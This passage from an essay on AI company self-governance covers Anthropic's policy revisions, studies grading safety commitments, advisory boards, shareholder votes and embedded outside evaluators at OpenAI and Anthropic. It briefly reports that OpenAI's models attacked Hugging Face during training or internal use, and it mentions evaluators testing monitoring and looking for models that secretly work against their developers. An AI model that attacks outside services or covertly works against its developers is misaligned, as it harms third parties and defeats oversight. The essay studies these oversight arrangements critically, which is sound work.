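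Anthropic's change to its security rules in May 2025 is harder to defend, because it narrowed a promise just before the company had to keep it. Its policy required stronger protection against theft for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. The old text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the people this protection had to stop. On 14 May Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later it applied the stronger standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been right that no company could stop such people.

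Even so, Anthropic did put the stronger safeguards in place, including classifiers, which are programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better classifiers. This is the company's own account, and fear of lawsuits might have had the same effect, but outsiders can at least confirm that the classifiers exist by having a request blocked.

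The larger change came with version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had to hold back a model, or stop training it, if it could not provide the safeguards required for the model's level of danger. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from a more ambitious list of measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic publishes goals for its own safety work and grades its progress, but says the goals are not "hard commitments". In April it clarified that it could still pause development when the policy did not require it to.

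Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they were a poor way to persuade others of the danger. The political climate had turned against regulation. Finally, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for more capable models. For example, Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

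These reasons explain why the old promise was difficult to keep, but a promise to stop is useful precisely when the safeguards are not ready. Like the Windfall Clause, an if-then promise requires little of a firm until its condition is close to being met. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", so nobody will learn whether it would have stopped.

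In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the AI governance centre GovAI conclude that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to make a promise it will not keep. They welcome the new risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, but note that these still rely mostly on what the company says about itself. They also worry that rivals will use the change in Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

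By July 2026 Anthropic's policy was in its ninth version in less than three years, and five of those versions had taken effect since February. Frequent revision lets a company learn from mistakes, but anyone checking whether Anthropic kept its promise has to find out which version was in force at the time.

### Grading the promises

Two studies from 2025 tried to measure compliance across the industry. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, examined eight promises that companies made to the Biden administration from July 2023 onwards. The promises included testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting on their limitations. The researchers broke each promise into specific criteria and gave credit only where public evidence showed a company had met them.

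OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while the average for the 16 companies was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers someone would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security could score zero by keeping its defences secret. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but a company could show a confidential report to an outside auditor and publish the auditor's conclusion. Without something like that, the public cannot tell whether a company has good security or none.

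In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the supporting text and their reasons. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated that a company would score 54% if its framework copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. To illustrate the method with two equally weighted criteria, if one company scored 80% and 0% and another scored 0% and 60%, their overall scores would be 40% and 30%, but a company that copied the best practice on each criterion would score 70%.

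| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which companies could improve without new science. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. The frameworks also rarely specified who makes the final decision, so it was often unclear who could delay a model that failed a safety test.

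The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. SaferAI's own staff helped write the benchmark, and no AI company has had decades to learn from accidents, as airlines have. According to the paper, its scores involve judgement and record whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is.

Neither study measures what staff do when a launch is at stake. A company could raise its SaferAI score by copying a rival's text, which would be decoupling if daily practice stayed the same. Counting broken promises instead would favour firms that make vague ones. If one firm promises tests every three months and finishes three days late, while another promises tests "as appropriate" and runs them once a year, only the first has broken its promise. Even a perfect score would not show that a company had acted differently because of its promise.

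Specific failures are sometimes more informative than scores:

- In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never received it. OpenAI had by then dissolved the team.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published safety information only weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had described the early version as experimental.
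- xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised one within three months. It took about six.

The computing pledge is the most serious of these because it would have taken a scarce resource away from products. OpenAI had given itself four years to meet it, so in 2024 it could say that there was still time, but it could no longer say that after closing the team.

### Advisory boards and what became of them

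Some companies have invited outsiders to advise them instead of binding themselves to rules. An adviser can warn the managers but has no power to stop them.

| Body | Power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board, promised in 2014 | Never made public | Google never named its members |
| DeepMind Health's independent reviewers, 2016 | Could inspect the work and publish criticism | Ended after Google took over the health unit |
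| Google's external AI council, 2019 | Advice only | Dissolved nine days after Google announced it |
| Axon's AI ethics board, 2018 | Advice before product launches, with public reports | Nine of 12 members resigned in 2022 |

After selling DeepMind to Google in 2014, its founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to those that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. DeepMind had little bargaining power, as resource dependence theory would predict. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to it that year. The founders could threaten to leave, but Google already owned the company and paid for its computers.

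Google closed its external council before it had met, after employees objected to one of its members. It had announced the eight members in March 2019. More than 2,000 employees then signed a petition against Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants, and one member resigned. The employees had no formal power over the council, but they had influence because Google could not easily replace them.

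Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, provides the best evidence that advisers can change a product. In 2019 its advisory board recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being. The board published its reasons, and its members included well-known critics of policing technology, so ignoring the advice would have been embarrassing. But Axon also doubted that the technology was accurate enough, and might have waited even without the advice.

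In 2022 Axon's ethics board voted eight to four against even a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, which led Axon to pause the project. This supports Hirschman's view that people have most influence when others would miss them, but the members could use the threat of resigning only once. In December 2025, long after most of them had left, Axon began a trial of facial recognition on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada.

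### Shareholders' votes and xAI's legal form

Shareholders who want more disclosure can put a resolution to a company's annual meeting. Most of these resolutions are only requests, so the board may refuse even if a majority votes in favour. Strong support can still embarrass directors, and investors often withdraw a resolution when the company agrees to part of it before the vote.

At Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, about 21% of votes in December 2023 supported a resolution asking for a report on the risk that the company's AI would spread false information. A year later, about 36% supported one on how Microsoft obtains data for training AI. At Alphabet, a 2024 resolution on false information received about 18%.

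Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, which may explain why the resolution there did worse than the one at Microsoft. If they voted against it and all the other shareholders took part, it won about 37% of the remaining votes (18 ÷ 49). At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes, so he could defeat a resolution that every other shareholder supported. Anthropic's founders now have the same kind of protection. The founders decide whether shareholder resolutions at these companies pass, though the votes can still show what outside investors think.

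A controlling founder can also undo a company's formal commitment to the public. Elon Musk registered xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation with the purpose of having a positive effect on society. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, about ten weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI did not announce the change. The change probably made little practical difference, since benefit corporations' directors have wide discretion and few people can sue them. But outsiders went on describing xAI as a benefit corporation for more than a year, so it kept some of the reputation that came with the status.

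### Assessors inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, outsiders have been able to work inside OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices to check some of what the companies do. Earlier, in June, METR (2026) tested an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly remotely and under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results.

In September, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same day. Both companies also signed up to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

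| Assessor | Company | Task | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people on site |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Test models and their safeguards | Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring | Two planned assessments |
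| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Check OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study models' inner workings during training | No published end date |

Most of this work concerns models during training and internal use, the stage at which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

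#### What they may see

Anthropic has given METR's team laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk staff, and encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. It is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

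OpenAI lets assessors from Transluce examine some unreleased models, training records and monitoring systems, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says their access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objecting that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This rule would probably make an employee hesitate to report a failed test. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more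 people, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise to give them access like an employee's. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, whose terms are less demanding, and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz is right on the published terms, though OpenAI could still keep the promise later.

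#### What they may publish

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in categories they agreed on beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR can say whether it thinks a removal was justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows how much those removals can cover. METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers to move faster, which is a legitimate worry even from a safety point of view. Readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing that evidence, though they at least know that it is missing.

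According to NPR, the report raised concern that the leading companies were close to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and it prompted calls for regulation. An arrangement that existed only for show would be unlikely to produce such unflattering publicity just before Anthropic's listing.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as essential to the deal.

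Transluce has accepted a stricter limit, since it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public may therefore never learn what Transluce finds in models that OpenAI considers too risky to release. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive all of Transluce's findings. This could matter more than the public report, because it gives the committee a source of information other than OpenAI's managers.

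*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers often accept such delays so that criminals cannot exploit a flaw, but delaying a finding about how managers behaved mostly protects the company.

#### Who pays, and who can overrule them

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and office space. Accenture's independence is more open to doubt. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic pays Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses to adopt AI. Even if it received all of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest, the resulting $200 million a year would be well under 1% of its revenue. Accenture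 would therefore not depend on Anthropic to survive, but it might still be reluctant to upset a valuable partner.

None of the assessors can stop a model. Transluce can take a dispute over access or removals to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee. At Anthropic, the trust can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, but this power comes from a policy that Anthropic can revise.

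Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The writer SE Gyges objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and too many friends at AI companies, ties that METR has disclosed. METR does lack a bank supervisor's authority, but the reaction to its November report showed that information can matter without it.

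The companies have little obligation to continue. The accord is a pledge, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report. The Californian law requires companies to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. The European code calls for independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions, but not for a permanent team inside the company. If Anthropic wrote METR's access into its framework under Californian law, withdrawing that access without first changing the framework could cost the company up to $1 million per violation.

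The contracts are short. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI end in mid-January 2027. The two organisations have said they intend to carry out a broader assessment early that year but have not settled the details.
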